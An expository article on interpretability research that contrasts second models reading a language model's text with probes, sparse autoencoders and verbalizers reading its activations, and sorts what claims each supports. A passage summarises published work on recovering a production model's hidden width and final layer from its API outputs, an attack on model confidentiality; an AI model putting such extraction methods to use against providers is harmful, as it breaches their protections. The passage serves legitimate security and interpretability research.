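# Reading a model's outputs with a second model versus reading its internals

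## What a second network can be given to read

Interpretability research tries to work out what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Today it mainly studies large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates behavioural studies, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic ones, which examine the computation in between. Many methods are hard to classify this way because they use a second neural network to do the examining. That network may receive text the first one wrote or numbers the first one computed along the way, and the two cases support different claims.

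Suppose two teams study the same customer-service chatbot to learn when its answers are wrong. One team collects transcripts, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a classifier on the words. The other uses the same marks but trains its classifier on activations, the lists of numbers the chatbot computes internally as it processes each conversation. Both classifiers do well on new conversations, and both teams claim to show what the model thinks. If a different chatbot had written the same words, the transcript classifier would make the same predictions because it receives only the words, but the activation classifier's predictions could change because the other chatbot would compute different numbers.

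Published work comes close to both halves of this example. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients and fitted a regression formula to the replies. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for white patients who were otherwise alike, close to an adjustment that medical societies have dropped. Han and colleagues write that such a formula reflects how far the models "perceive" each variable, though the regression used only the replies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", describes a method that takes numbers from inside the model as input. Both papers use much the same mental vocabulary, so that vocabulary is a poor guide to what the researchers measured.

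### Tokens, weights and activations

The target model is the model that a claim is about. The reader is the second network, which is trained or prompted to produce a statement about the target.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; it might split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful". Its weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm, which turns input into output through a series of steps that correspond roughly to the model's layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the activations that most methods use. In the Qwen2.5 models that Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) studied in *Grounding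 Probes*, each vector has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries. A method may need only one vector. For example, the baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes the vector at a single token after layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights.

Layers do not replace the vector they receive. Each one adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. A standard layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. If h(0) is the vector that stands for the token at the start, and a(k) and m(k) are what attention and the MLP add at layer k, then after layer ℓ the stream holds

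h(ℓ) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)].

If the residual stream had two entries instead of thousands, a token's vector might start at (1, 0). Attention adds (0.5, 2) and the MLP adds (−1, 1), so the vector after the first layer is (0.5, 3).

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, so 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.25 becomes −1.39. Some companies return log-probabilities to customers along with the text. These are also outputs, but they reveal a little more about the model's internals than the text does. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) shows that the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" equals the final vector's product with one fixed direction. Someone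 who has both numbers has therefore measured the final vector along one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even this measurement is often unavailable. The study had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they gave users no log-probabilities.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Asked for 17 × 6, a model may first write that 10 × 6 is 60 and that 7 × 6 is 42. This reasoning is output, so a second model trained on it is reading text. Providers differ in what they show outsiders as the chain of thought. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) distinguishes the hidden reasoning that a customer pays for, the provider's short summary of it, and the final answer. For the OpenAI models in that study, the raw reasoning never appeared and the summary was often empty. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral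 return the reasoning itself, according to the survey of providers in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

### Probes, dictionaries and a way to score them

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. In its usual form it multiplies each entry of the vector h by a learned coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

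For the vector (0.5, 3) from above, a past-tense probe with w = (2, 0.5) and b = −1.5 gives a total of 1, which corresponds to a 0.73 probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Researchers keep probes small because a large one could itself compute the label from almost any input that contained the sentence.

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, doesn't need anyone to choose a label in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of z, which pushes most entries towards zero. The vector for "Paris" might be rebuilt as four times one direction plus two times another. Someone then reads the texts on which each direction is most active and labels it,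 perhaps as "capital cities" or "French". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this labelling after training with a newer design that replaces the code z with an English description. The description comes from a verbalizer, a language model that receives activations and describes them in words.

Much of the evidence on probes and other detectors is reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector scores two faulty answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound answers 0.5 and 0.1. It scores the faulty answer higher in three of the four faulty-sound pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

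AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks responses. Rathmayr and colleagues built detectors for responses that make claims their source documents do not support. Their best detector reached an AUROC of 0.894 on 2,700 test responses, against 0.864 for LettuceDetect, an existing detector that works from the text. But at the default cut-off of 0.5, LettuceDetect had the higher F1 (0.792 against 0.763), a score that penalises both false alarms and misses.

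### Why text and weights together fix the activations

Anyone with a model's weights and the complete text can recompute its activations. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use this in *DiFR* to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises. The checker feeds the whole conversation, prompt and reply, through a trusted copy in one pass and gets the activations at every token. One pass is enough because the vector at each token depends only on the text up to that point (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). Deliberate randomness enters after the activations are computed, when the model draws a token from its probabilities.

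The recomputed numbers will usually differ slightly from the originals, because computers round and the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the rounding. These differences can accumulate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its top-scoring token. Engineers can remove the differences in a fixed set-up, and *Vosti* (2026) describes a system whose stored internal states equal the recomputed ones.

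Activations record how a particular set of weights processes a particular text, so a match between text and activations does not show who wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could take any passage, run it through the model, and hand over activations that pass the check. Likewise, the classifier from the chatbot's second team would give a typed-in human answer the same score as an identical answer from the chatbot, provided the chatbot had processed both in the same context.

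The text is also recoverable from the activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard models two different prompts almost never produce the same final vector, and they found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. The proof does not rule out collisions that a designer forces, for instance by rounding the weights coarsely. The paper's procedure recovers the prompt one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". The procedure runs each of the three tokens through the model and keeps a, because it yields the observed first vector. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and keeps b, because "a b" yields the observed second vector.

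For someone who holds the weights, the text and its activations contain the same information. But the target has already processed the text to produce the activations, and this may have put some fact in a form that a small probe can detect. A reader without the target's weights has to process the text with its own, which may bring out different facts. The evidence suggests that it matters which model does the processing. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), a probe for identifying important reasoning steps scored 78.3% on one problem set using activations from GPT-OSS, the model it was trained on. It scored between 50.1% and 55.2% on activations from four other models. The researchers had first aligned those activations with GPT-OSS's, and some of the drop may come from that step. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a cleaner design, training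 a new probe on each model's activations with the same labels.

Even the storage format of the weights affects the activations. Karvonen and colleagues could tell from the activations for two output tokens whether a provider had rounded its weights to four bits. Rathmayr and colleagues' AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when they accidentally ran a model at a different numerical precision from the one used to fit the probe.

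Having the complete text is also a demanding condition, because that text includes any instructions the company placed before the conversation and any hidden chain of thought. An outsider with the weights but only the visible transcript would compute activations for a different text from the one the model processed.

### Three questions that sort the methods

For any method, it helps to ask what the second network reads, what it was trained to predict, and which model's weights did the processing.

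A surrogate is a model that researchers study in place of the target. A conventional surrogate S only has to give about the same output as the target M for the same input x, which *Latent Debate* (2025) writes as S(x) ≈ M(x). Han and colleagues' regression is one example. Verbalizers differ from one another mainly in their training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train theirs to write descriptions from which another network can rebuild the activation. Activation oracles, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places in the same family, learn to answer questions about the activations they receive.

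| Method | What the reader takes in | What it was trained to predict | Whose weights did the processing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation surrogate | The inputs given to the target | The target's outputs | The surrogate's | Han and colleagues |
| Text monitor | The target's answers or chain of thought, with or without the prompt | A label such as "unsupported"; a prompted judge may have no training for the task | The monitor's | LettuceDetect |
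| Observer probe | Activations of another model that processes the target's text | A label | The observer's, then the probe's | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Probe on the target | The target's activations | A label | The target's, then the probe's | *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* |
| Sparse autoencoder | The target's activations | The same activations, rebuilt from a few directions | The target's, then the autoencoder's | Barez and colleagues |
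| Verbalizer | The target's activations | A description that allows the activation to be rebuilt, or answers to questions | The target's, then the verbalizer's | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |

The observer probe is the row most likely to mislead, because papers on it discuss hidden states and layers that belong to the observer, not to the model that wrote the response. In Rathmayr and colleagues' method, a frozen model processes the source documents, the question and the finished response, and a probe reads that model's activations. The method uses only the text from the model that wrote the response. Rathmayr and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage, because one probe then works for any chatbot, including those whose internals are closed. They also found the observer's activations far more useful than its answers when asked directly. Asking the same four observers whether a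 response contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs from 0.418 to 0.728, while the probes gave 0.879 to 0.894. This finding is about what an observer computes when it processes a response, and it leaves open whether the model that wrote the response computed anything similar.

Second networks are as common in the lower half of the table as in the upper half. A probe is a very small one. A sparse autoencoder is larger, and Barez and colleagues describe pipelines in which a language model labels its directions. Anthropic's method uses three copies of the same model: a frozen target, a verbalizer that describes the target's activations in English, and a reconstructor that turns each description back into an activation. Training changes the verbalizer and the reconstructor, so the descriptions come from a network that is no longer identical to the target. They can also be wrong, and Anthropic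 reports some that mention details found nowhere in the conversation. For that reason, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compares a verbalizer with the same model given only the text. A reader who knows only that a method uses a second network can therefore infer very little about whether its result concerns the target's computation.

The training column needs the same attention, because a method can do well at its training task without doing what its name suggests. An imitation surrogate succeeds when its outputs match, however it produces them. A sparse autoencoder succeeds when a few directions reconstruct the vector, even if nobody can find a sensible label for some of those directions. The gap is wider for verbalizers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their reconstruction objective doesn't require the description to be readable or related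 in meaning to the activation. They keep it in ordinary English by first training the verbalizer on summaries of the preceding text, then penalising drift during the main training.

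## Deciding which claims the outputs can support

A result from a second network may support a modest claim about the target model but not a stronger one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a common mismatch in which researchers show that a probe can detect a concept in a network's activations, then report that the network computes the concept. The paper recommends that authors state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Similarly, claims about a language model may concern what it does, which inputs its answer depends on, what its internal states represent, or the steps by which it computes.

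### Four kinds of claim

Han and colleagues' kidney study can illustrate all four. A behaviour claim describes what the model does, such as how large GPT-4's estimates are for a given group of patients. Outputs are the right evidence for this kind of claim, and the main difficulty is sampling. A model that makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen questions could still have a true error rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would make no errors on that many questions about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to questions drawn in the same way.

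A dependence claim identifies the parts of the input that affect the answer, for example, that changing the patient's race changes the estimate. Outputs can establish this too, if the researcher controls the inputs. Existing transcripts are weaker evidence, because if the Black patients in them were also older, age might explain the difference. With simulated patients, a researcher can change only the race. Deleting or replacing part of a prompt works on the same principle.

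A representation claim is about internal states, for example that GPT-4 has a state that encodes the patient's race. Outputs can establish a weak version of this claim. If two prompts differ only in race and lead to different next-token probabilities, the activations after each layer must differ somewhere, since identical activations would have led to identical probabilities. But outputs don't show where the activations differ, or whether a small probe could detect the difference. Equal outputs don't rule out an encoding of race either, because the model may have computed the distinction without using it.

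A claim about computation describes the steps a model takes to reach its answer. GPT-4 might estimate a value from the other variables and multiply it by a factor for race, or it might recall a figure for a similar patient and adjust it. Outputs can rule out a procedure that predicts different answers from the ones GPT-4 gives, but they can't distinguish between procedures that predict the same answers.

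### Properties of the text and properties of the model

It also matters whether a label describes the text or the model that wrote it. One way to check is to imagine that a different model had written the same words. The answer to "Is this sentence supported by its source?" would stay the same, but the answer to "Does the model believe this sentence?" might change, because one model could have learned the fact while the other was following an instruction to assert it.

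LettuceDetect and the observer probes from Rathmayr and colleagues both predict whether a source supports a response. That is a property of the text, so neither method needs activations from the model that wrote the response.

Some properties of a model are easy to observe from outside, such as whether a chatbot gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. Belief is harder, partly because the word has several meanings. It can mean a tendency to assert a sentence in many settings and to act on it, in which case a statement about a model's beliefs is a behaviour claim that further queries can test. The same statement is a representation claim if belief means an internal state that marks the sentence as true. Researchers who report on a model's beliefs need to choose a definition before they can decide what evidence to use.

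A classifier's training labels can determine whether it predicts a property of the text or of the model. When annotators mark transcripts as deceptive or honest from the words alone, a classifier trained on those labels learns to predict the annotators' judgement of the text, even if its input is the model's activations. Labelling a property of the model requires information from outside the transcript, such as how its developers trained it or how it answered the same question elsewhere.

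### Why activations add no information about the text

For properties of the text, there is a limit on what activations can add. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that activations cannot contain more information about such a label than the text does. They use mutual information, the average amount by which learning the activations R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

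I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half of all responses are supported by their sources, H(T) is one bit, and activations that always showed whether a response was supported would provide that whole bit.

For a model with fixed weights, the activations are a function of the text S, so R = f(S). A function can map two texts to the same vector and lose the difference between them, but it cannot map one text to two vectors. Anything that can be predicted from f(S) can therefore be predicted from S, by computing f first. This is the data-processing inequality:

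I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S).

If different texts always produce different activations, f has an inverse. The same argument then applies from activations to text, so the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that activations are unique in this way. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that different prompts almost never produce the same activations, which supports the assumption for current language models.

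The inequality describes an ideal predictor, and actual probes can fall well short of it. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using vectors either from BERT, an early language model, or from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the label and the fastText probe left 0.39. In Basque, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe only 0.29. BERT's vectors determine which word is present, so they must contain at least as much information about the label as fastText's, and the Basque BERT probe must have failed to extract some of it.

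Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define information for a learner with limited data, so processing a text can increase the information the learner gets from it. When a probe on activations beats a text classifier at predicting a property of the text, the property is easier to extract from the activations than from the text.

The limit no longer holds when the label depends on the weights. Let Θ stand for the weights of whichever model wrote the text. The activations now depend on both text and weights, and the inequality becomes

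I(T; f(S, Θ)) ≤ I(T; S, Θ).

The right-hand side can be larger than I(T; S). Suppose models A and B write "The bridge opened in 1932" equally often. A learned the date in training and B is guessing, and the label records whether the writer had learned it. Both write the same sentence, so the text provides zero bits about the label. The writers' activations may differ, and could provide the full bit. An observer model has the same weights whichever model wrote the sentence, so the original limit still applies to its activations.

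Many studies examine only one target model, so its weights are constant and the original inequality holds even for labels such as belief. But the inequality then describes an ideal predictor that could work out how that model would process any text. An actual text classifier would have to learn this from labelled examples, and could easily fail on unfamiliar ones.

### Two networks that add modulo 12

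Claims about computation have a separate problem, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods. Imagine two networks that add the numbers 0 to 11 modulo 12, as on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. The first uses a table of 144 units, one for each pair of numbers, and each unit stores an answer. Given 10 and 3, it switches on the unit for that pair, which outputs 1. The second network rotates an angle. It turns 10 into 300°, adds 90° for the 3, and reaches 390°, which is the same direction as 30° and therefore gives 1.

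The two networks give the same outputs on all 144 inputs. A second model that reads only those outputs would receive identical data from each network, so it would have to return the same result for both, whatever its size or training. More queries would not help, because there are no other inputs.

Changing an intermediate state does distinguish the two networks. Adding 30° to the rotating network's angle just before it reads off the answer raises every answer by one, so 10 + 3 gives 2 and 4 + 4 gives 9. Switching off the table network's unit for 10 and 3 makes it fail on that sum, but it still gets the other 143 right. The rotating network has no component that serves only one sum.

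He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove a similar result for noisy systems. They constructed a network with feedback between its units and a chain without feedback, such that both have the same output probabilities two steps after the input. Their measure of evidence, D*, is the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. To establish a claim with error probability α, an experiment needs on average at least

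log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, that is 30 trials. If the experiment only sets the input and reads the output two steps later, D* is zero for any claim on which the two systems differ, and no number of trials is enough. Recording one interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that ordinary training can produce such pairs. The researchers trained small networks to add modulo 59 and reported two main algorithms among those that reached perfect accuracy. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, much like the rotating network above. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial, every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on one line through the centre, so the line gives the sum. This method fails for numbers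 opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the dial. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Trained networks solve this by combining several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers kept only one circle in a pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%.

The two algorithms give the same final answers but different scores. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the clock algorithm gives a candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The pizza algorithm multiplies that score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. On the 12-hour dial, the correct answer to 3 + 3 keeps its full score, while the correct answer to 1 + 5 gets half. Zhong and colleagues used this pattern as evidence for the pizza algorithm, so an interface that returns scores can reveal more about the computation than one that returns only answers.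 Their explanation also includes a behaviour claim about one component, that the MLP doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed this by listing the MLP's outputs for every possible input, which left open how the MLP does the doubling.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the conclusion that these networks learned different algorithms. They analysed the trained models that Zhong and colleagues released and found that groups of first-layer neurons formed the same disc-shaped pattern in the clock model as in the pizza model. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximations to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors, but acknowledges that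 they differ at a lower level. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. These disputes make the clock and the pizza weaker evidence about what training produces. They don't affect the table and the rotating angle, which differ by design.

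Counting components avoids the problem of naming algorithms. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to perfect accuracy on another task, tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. They then replaced the activations of chosen units with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed accordingly. The smallest set that controlled the output more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

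### What queries can recover

Outputs can determine some internal facts when the architecture is known. A language model computes its token scores by multiplying its final vector, which has d entries, by a matrix. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore has 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only d independent ways. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proves a matching restriction for the probabilities. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this structure to find the width d of two OpenAI models, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also recovered both models' final layers for under $20.

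These results hold only if the model ends in a matrix of this kind and its interface returns the full set of scores or lets users reconstruct it. There must also be more prompts than the model has dimensions, and the final vectors and W must both use every dimension. GPT-2 Small violates the last condition. It has 768 dimensions but effectively uses 757, and the method found 757. Carlini and colleagues also prove that outputs cannot determine W exactly in standard models. Their method recovers it only up to a linear transformation, meaning an unknown change of coordinates.

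*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that the complete next-token probabilities determine the final vector, again up to a linear transformation and provided that part of W has full rank. This is an exception to the idea that claims about representations need internal access. A linear probe can do as well on the transformed vector as on the original, so a researcher with complete probabilities could test whether a label is readable from the final vector without seeing that vector. The researcher still couldn't examine earlier layers or the steps that produced the final vector.

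Few outsiders now have access to complete probabilities, since OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to Carlini and colleagues. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume access only to the log-probability of each token the model produces. Across 32 open models, their estimates of width had an average error of 23% and were exact for four. When they also used response times, they estimated depth and total size to within about 53% for models above three billion parameters. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. Even perfect estimates would describe only the architecture, and two models with the same width and depth can compute differently.

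### Why full access can leave several explanations

Access to the internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the rules for judging it leave only one candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms could be mapped onto the network in ways that passed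 all the intervention tests, with 159 such mappings in total.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, because their units are shared across many tasks.

The evidence from language models so far is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied two-step questions in three models with one to two billion parameters. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character shifted the models' preferred answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. When the full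 group changed the answer, non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such subsets were more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 with high confidence), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high after seeing some of the results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this ambiguity. Sometimes many explanations fit the same observations, and it helps to restrict which explanations are admissible. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own, and researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart. If several explanations remain, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them.

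How much this matters depends on the wording of the claim. Méloux et al. accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. He et al. show that some mechanistic claims don't need one either. They studied attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention layer, in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. To show that a model needs at most three heads for a task, they had to find only one set that works, and they confirmed 220 of 223 claims of this form. Showing that no smaller set is enough meant ruling out every smaller set, and testing all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Using both kinds of evidence, they showed that recalling capital cities took exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three in the 0.5 and 3 billion parameter models from the same family, although all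 three models were at least 99.9% accurate. These counts are exact even if other sets of two or three heads would work as well.

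## Methods that apply a second network to a model's text

He et al. could count attention heads because they could intervene on the models' internals. People who study a commercial chatbot usually have only its text, and several current methods use a second network to analyze that text.

The earliest related methods fit a simple model to a complicated one's answers. In the 1990s, researchers trained decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, to reproduce the outputs of neural networks. LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple model around a single input. It deletes random words from a sentence, records how the target's answer changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. If deleting "not" from "not a good film" moves a classifier from negative to positive, "not" gets a large coefficient. Because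 LIME controls the inputs, it can support a dependence claim about sentences close to the original, but not a claim about computation, since the target may not compute a weighted sum. *Latent Debate* raises this objection to any surrogate that only copies inputs and outputs, and builds its own surrogate from the target's hidden states. Separate tests check whether a surrogate that gives the target's answers also computes them in the same way.

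### Observer probes

Many chatbots answer from documents that a search step retrieves for them, but they still write things the documents don't support. The Grounding Probe of Rathmayr and colleagues, the observer probe introduced earlier, detects such errors in five steps:

1. Join the documents, the question and the response into one text, and run the observer on it once without generating anything.
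2. Take the activations after one layer near the middle of the observer, for the response tokens only.
3. Average them. Two tokens with vectors (0.5, 3) and (1.5, 1) would give (1, 2).
4. Rescale each entry to a common spread, then keep only the 512 directions along which the training vectors vary most.
5. Apply logistic regression, the probe formula given earlier, to get the probability that the response contains an unsupported claim.

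Steps 4 and 5 amount to one multiplication by a fixed vector and take less than half a millisecond. The observer's pass takes 60 to 198 milliseconds, depending on its size.

Averaging over the response worked better than using a single token in all 28 combinations of layer and observer that Rathmayr and colleagues tried. Using the final layer instead of the middle one lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078. Step 4 prevents the probe from overfitting its training data. Without it, the probe on the largest observer scored 0.9995 on the training responses and only 0.801 on new ones. A stronger penalty on large coefficients worked about as well as the projection, so the number 512 has no special significance.

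The training data were 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported passages. The responses came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Each observer has one probe for all six models, and these probes had the AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 reported above.

Those figures are somewhat inflated because the six models differ so much in how often they err. GPT-4 wrote something unsupported in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%. A detector that scored each response only by the error rate of the model that wrote it would reach about 0.72 on the pooled test set. Within each model's responses, the best probe averaged 0.857. It also seems to work on models it wasn't trained on. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data, they found that the probe's score fell by at most about 0.02 on average,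 though all six models date from 2023.

The probes scored much higher than the same observers did when asked directly, but the comparison was uneven because the probes had 15,090 labelled examples and the observers had one untuned prompt. The lowest prompted score, 0.418 from Llama 3.1 8B, is below chance, which may reflect a badly suited prompt, and the paper reports all the prompted scores as lower bounds. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the labels account for a good part of the gap. Probes trained on whether answers to general questions were correct, with no source documents, reached only 0.642 to 0.723 on the same test. These probes also differed in layer, precision and projection, but they had far more training examples.

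At most, these results show that a linear function of an observer's activations predicts human judgements of whether a response is supported, for responses like those in RAGTruth. On HaluEval, another benchmark, the same probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

The results show that a probe can detect groundedness from a response's text and its sources. They do not support any claim about how the generator (the model that wrote the response) works, because the probe would give the same words the same score whichever chatbot had written them.

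Rathmayr and colleagues did not run a probe on the generator's own activations, though they could have for the four open generators. It would have shown how much accuracy the observer gives up. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) makes this comparison on RAGTruth responses from Mistral-7B, with the much smaller SmolLM2 as observer. The task was to find the exact token at which an unsupported passage begins. Detectors were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events better than AUROC. Guessing would score 0.005. The best detector on the observer scored 0.242, and the best on Mistral's own activations scored 0.221, though Mistral's activations did better with two of the five classifier designs. With only 57 starting tokens in the test set and a single training run, the difference is too small to show that either is better.

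There is firmer evidence from a related task. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors on five models to flag invented names, dates and citations, using labels from a language model with web search. They then ran each detector on text from the other four models. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the same detector achieved on its own model's text. Detectors built on larger models did better whoever had written the text, and text from larger models was harder for every detector. Both patterns make sense if success depends mainly on what the reading model knows. (The larger models also had more trainable parameters in their detectors, which may explain part of the first pattern.)

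Obeso and colleagues' tests probed a separate model before the Grounding Probe paper, in which Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that does so. Another earlier example is LLM-Check, a 2024 method that uses an auxiliary model's hidden states to detect errors in a single response, according to Li, Ma and Wang (2026) in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*.

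### Sparse autoencoders on a reader model

A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of candidate properties at once, which is useful to someone who is comparing two chatbots and may not know which property to train a probe on. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run documents through Llama 3.3 70B, which they call the reader, and feed its activations after layer 50 to an autoencoder that the company Goodfire trained on activations from that layer. The autoencoder has 65,536 directions, most of them with a short English label. For each document, the method keeps each direction's highest activation on any token, which gives a list of the concepts that occur somewhere in the document.

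To compare chatbots, Jiang and colleagues give them the same prompts and count how often each direction is active in the responses. If a direction labelled "asks for clarification" is active in 300 of 1,000 responses from one chatbot and 100 of 1,000 from another, the difference is 20 percentage points. A language model relabels the 200 directions with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. In a separate prompt, a language model then checks each hypothesis against the responses, because the labels can be wrong.

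In a comparison of ten leading models, Grok-4 was 46 points more likely than the next-highest model to end with an open offer of further help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 51 points more likely than the next-highest model to begin with an eager phrase such as "Certainly!". Across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, each generation acknowledged trade-offs more often than the one before.

The method also used fewer tokens than two baselines in which a language model listed the differences between responses. Comparisons among many models took 3.5 million tokens with the method, against 25.3 and 27.5 million with the baselines. Most of this saving comes from the reader processing each response only once, while the baselines must process it again for every comparison. With only two sets of responses to compare, the baselines used about twice as many tokens as the autoencoder and covered the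 differences about as well or slightly better.

The directions in all these results belong to an autoencoder for Llama, and Grok-4 may have nothing that corresponds to them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their work as interpreting data. They also applied the method to film descriptions and internet comments written by people. A direction for dramatic confrontations was more often active on descriptions of action films, but this isn't evidence about the brains of the people who wrote them. The same applies when the writer is a language model. The autoencoder's output supports a claim about behaviour, that one model's responses to these prompts show some property more often than another's.

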